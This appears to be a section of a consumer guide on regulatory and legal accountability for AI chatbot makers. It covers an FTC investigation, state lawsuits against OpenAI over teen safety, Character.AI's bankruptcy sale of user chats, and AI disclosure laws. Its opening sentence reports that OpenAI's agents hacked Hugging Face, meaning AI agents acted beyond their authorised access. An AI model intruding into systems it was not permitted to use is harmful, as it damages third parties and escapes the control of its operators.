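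The FTC has also reportedly opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. According to the opinion column *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan), the investigation's reported subjects include controls on AI agents and the handling of consumers' data. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, says existing law already covers what companies' agents do. The investigation does not mean the FTC has found wrongdoing by any of the three.

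### States that are suing OpenAI

State attorneys general can bring their own cases, often under general consumer law. The Oregon Department of Justice warned in its 2024 guide for companies, *What you should know about how Oregon’s laws may affect your company*, that the state's trade-practices law already applied to AI. On 17 November 2026, the department used that law to sue OpenAI in Multnomah County Circuit Court.

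OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) describes a 53-page complaint in which Oregon accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe for children and seeks at least $2.035 billion. The state alleges that OpenAI often fails to confirm a parent's consent for an under-age user, and that ChatGPT for Teens didn't alert parents when a young user asked about subjects such as suicide. In the state's announcement, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026), Attorney General Dan Rayfield says that OpenAI knows ChatGPT is harming children. He told OPB that no particular incident in Oregon had prompted the suit.

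OpenAI did not immediately respond to OPB. It had answered similar suits by eight other states in October, saying that many competing products lacked its protections for young users and that "no system can be perfect". Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) adds that all the October allegations may date from before the teen mode. The states reply that it is far from clear the current version is any less dangerous. No court has yet decided who is right.

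Florida had sued OpenAI in June. Its complaint opens with a screenshot of the slogan "Built with safety in mind", followed by the words "Not so", according to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay. But OpenAI could argue that the slogan is puffery, since designers can have safety in mind and still fail. Florida would then have to show that parents reasonably took it as a factual promise. Oregon's allegation about alerts would be easier to decide, because it depends on whether OpenAI sent them.

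Lawsuits and independent ratings may also rely on the same evidence. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) cites Common Sense Media's assessment of Character.AI in a complaint against the company. Oregon's allegation about missing alerts closely resembles an October report by Common Sense Media's testers, which OpenAI disputes. A parent who reads a bad rating and then hears about a lawsuit may be hearing about the same tests twice.

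A lawsuit can produce more evidence because each side can demand relevant records from the other before trial. Oregon, for example, could ask for OpenAI's data on the disputed alerts. The public may not see those records, because courts can seal documents and many cases settle before trial. Fortune reports that Meta settled a case over teenagers' use of social media for $18 billion in August and agreed to stronger safety measures for children.

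### A privacy promise in a bankruptcy court

Character.AI's privacy policy told users, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." The company then went bankrupt and arranged to auction users' chats on 1 December 2026. The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). The lead bidder was a company formed a day before Character.AI picked it. The states say the buyer would not have to follow the privacy policy or honor users' requests to delete their data.

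The promise was specific enough that 42 attorneys general quoted it when they opposed the sale. A slogan about caring for users' privacy would have supported their case much less. American bankruptcy law also gives such promises some force, because a bankrupt company generally needs a court's approval to sell personal data in a way that violates its privacy policy. An independent ombudsman must first have the chance to advise on privacy.

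But the threat of a penalty does little to deter a bankrupt company, which has little left to lose. Character.AI's restrictions on minors have the same problem. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that these are voluntary and that a new owner could reverse them. The privacy promise was also narrower than it looked, because "for monetary consideration" leaves room to trade data for something other than money. Users of a companion app from a struggling company can't count on its privacy policy to outlast the company.

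### What disclosure laws require

Newer laws require the largest developers to publish certain information whether or not they want to advertise it.

| Law | When it applies | What developers must publish or have audited |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report on each new advanced model |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | A safety framework |
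| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Independent audits every year, starting in 2028 |
| EU AI Act | In stages; since August 2025 for new general-purpose models | A summary of the content used for training |

California also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, or about whether they follow their own frameworks. This gives some weight to documents that would otherwise rest only on the company's word. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The main duties apply to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue, and for those companies one fine would be less than 0.2% of revenue. In the EU, fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

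Punishing false statements can also encourage vague ones. If a company writes its own framework and can be penalized for breaking it, writing "we test for serious risks before release" is safer than writing "we run these six tests and delay the release if any fails". Lawmakers could avoid this by specifying what companies must measure. Independent audits may also help, provided the auditors can object to a framework that is too vague to break.

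Very little in these laws is meant for consumers. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that encouraged one teenager's suicide would fall far below that threshold. Companies must report critical safety incidents to state officials within 15 days, but the public sees only an anonymised annual summary, which doesn't help anyone choose between two products. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audit requirement as the first of its kind in any state, but that requirement also covers only large developers of advanced models, so it doesn't apply to most companion apps.

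The EU rule most visible to chatbot users requires that they know they are talking to an AI, but a notice saying so made no detectable difference in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues.

Another California law, SB 243, is closer to what parents need. Since January 2026, it has required operators of companion chatbots to publish how they respond to suicidal users. Parents can test an app and compare its responses with the published procedure. From July 2027, operators must also report how often they referred users to crisis services. Like OpenAI's hotline counts, these figures will mean little without the number of users who needed a referral.

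### Records that anyone can search

The FTC lists its cases on its website, and attorneys general publish many of their complaints. Oregon's Department of Justice has searchable databases of data breaches and consumer complaints. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, collects reports of harm involving AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that gathers AI incidents from the news.

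Public records differ in how much they prove. A court judgment after a trial is strong evidence. A consent order shows what a company agreed to do, usually without admitting the accusations. A complaint contains only one side's case. A breach notice is more credible than most company statements because the law requires it and it embarrasses the company, though the company may understate the damage. An entry in an incident database may be no more reliable than the newspaper article it came from.

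Searching only for an app's name can miss important records. Workado's order also mentions its old name, and Character.AI's bankruptcy is under Character Technologies, Inc. The terms of service usually give the company's legal name. Users can also check whether an agency has since cancelled an order, as the FTC did with Rytr's.

### Why the number of records misleads

The number of reports about a product depends on how many people use it and how often anyone reports a problem, as well as on how dangerous it is. Take two invented products:

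| | Large chatbot | Small companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 million | 50,000 |
| Users seriously harmed | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| People harmed | 50 | 5 |
| Share of cases that anyone reports | 40% | 5% |
| Expected reports | 20 | 0.25 |

The small app is 1,000 times as dangerous per user, but it has about a 78% chance of a clean record. By the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule for home tests, an app with 50,000 users, a 5% reporting rate and no reports could plausibly be harming one user in about 830. An unknown app's clean record is therefore very weak evidence of safety.

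Lawsuits exaggerate the difference because lawyers prefer to sue defendants who can pay. The eight October suits against OpenAI came on the same day from a coordinated campaign, so counting them as eight separate warnings overstates how much they add. It is more useful to read one of them for a specific failure, then find out whether the company has fixed it and whether anyone outside the company has checked.
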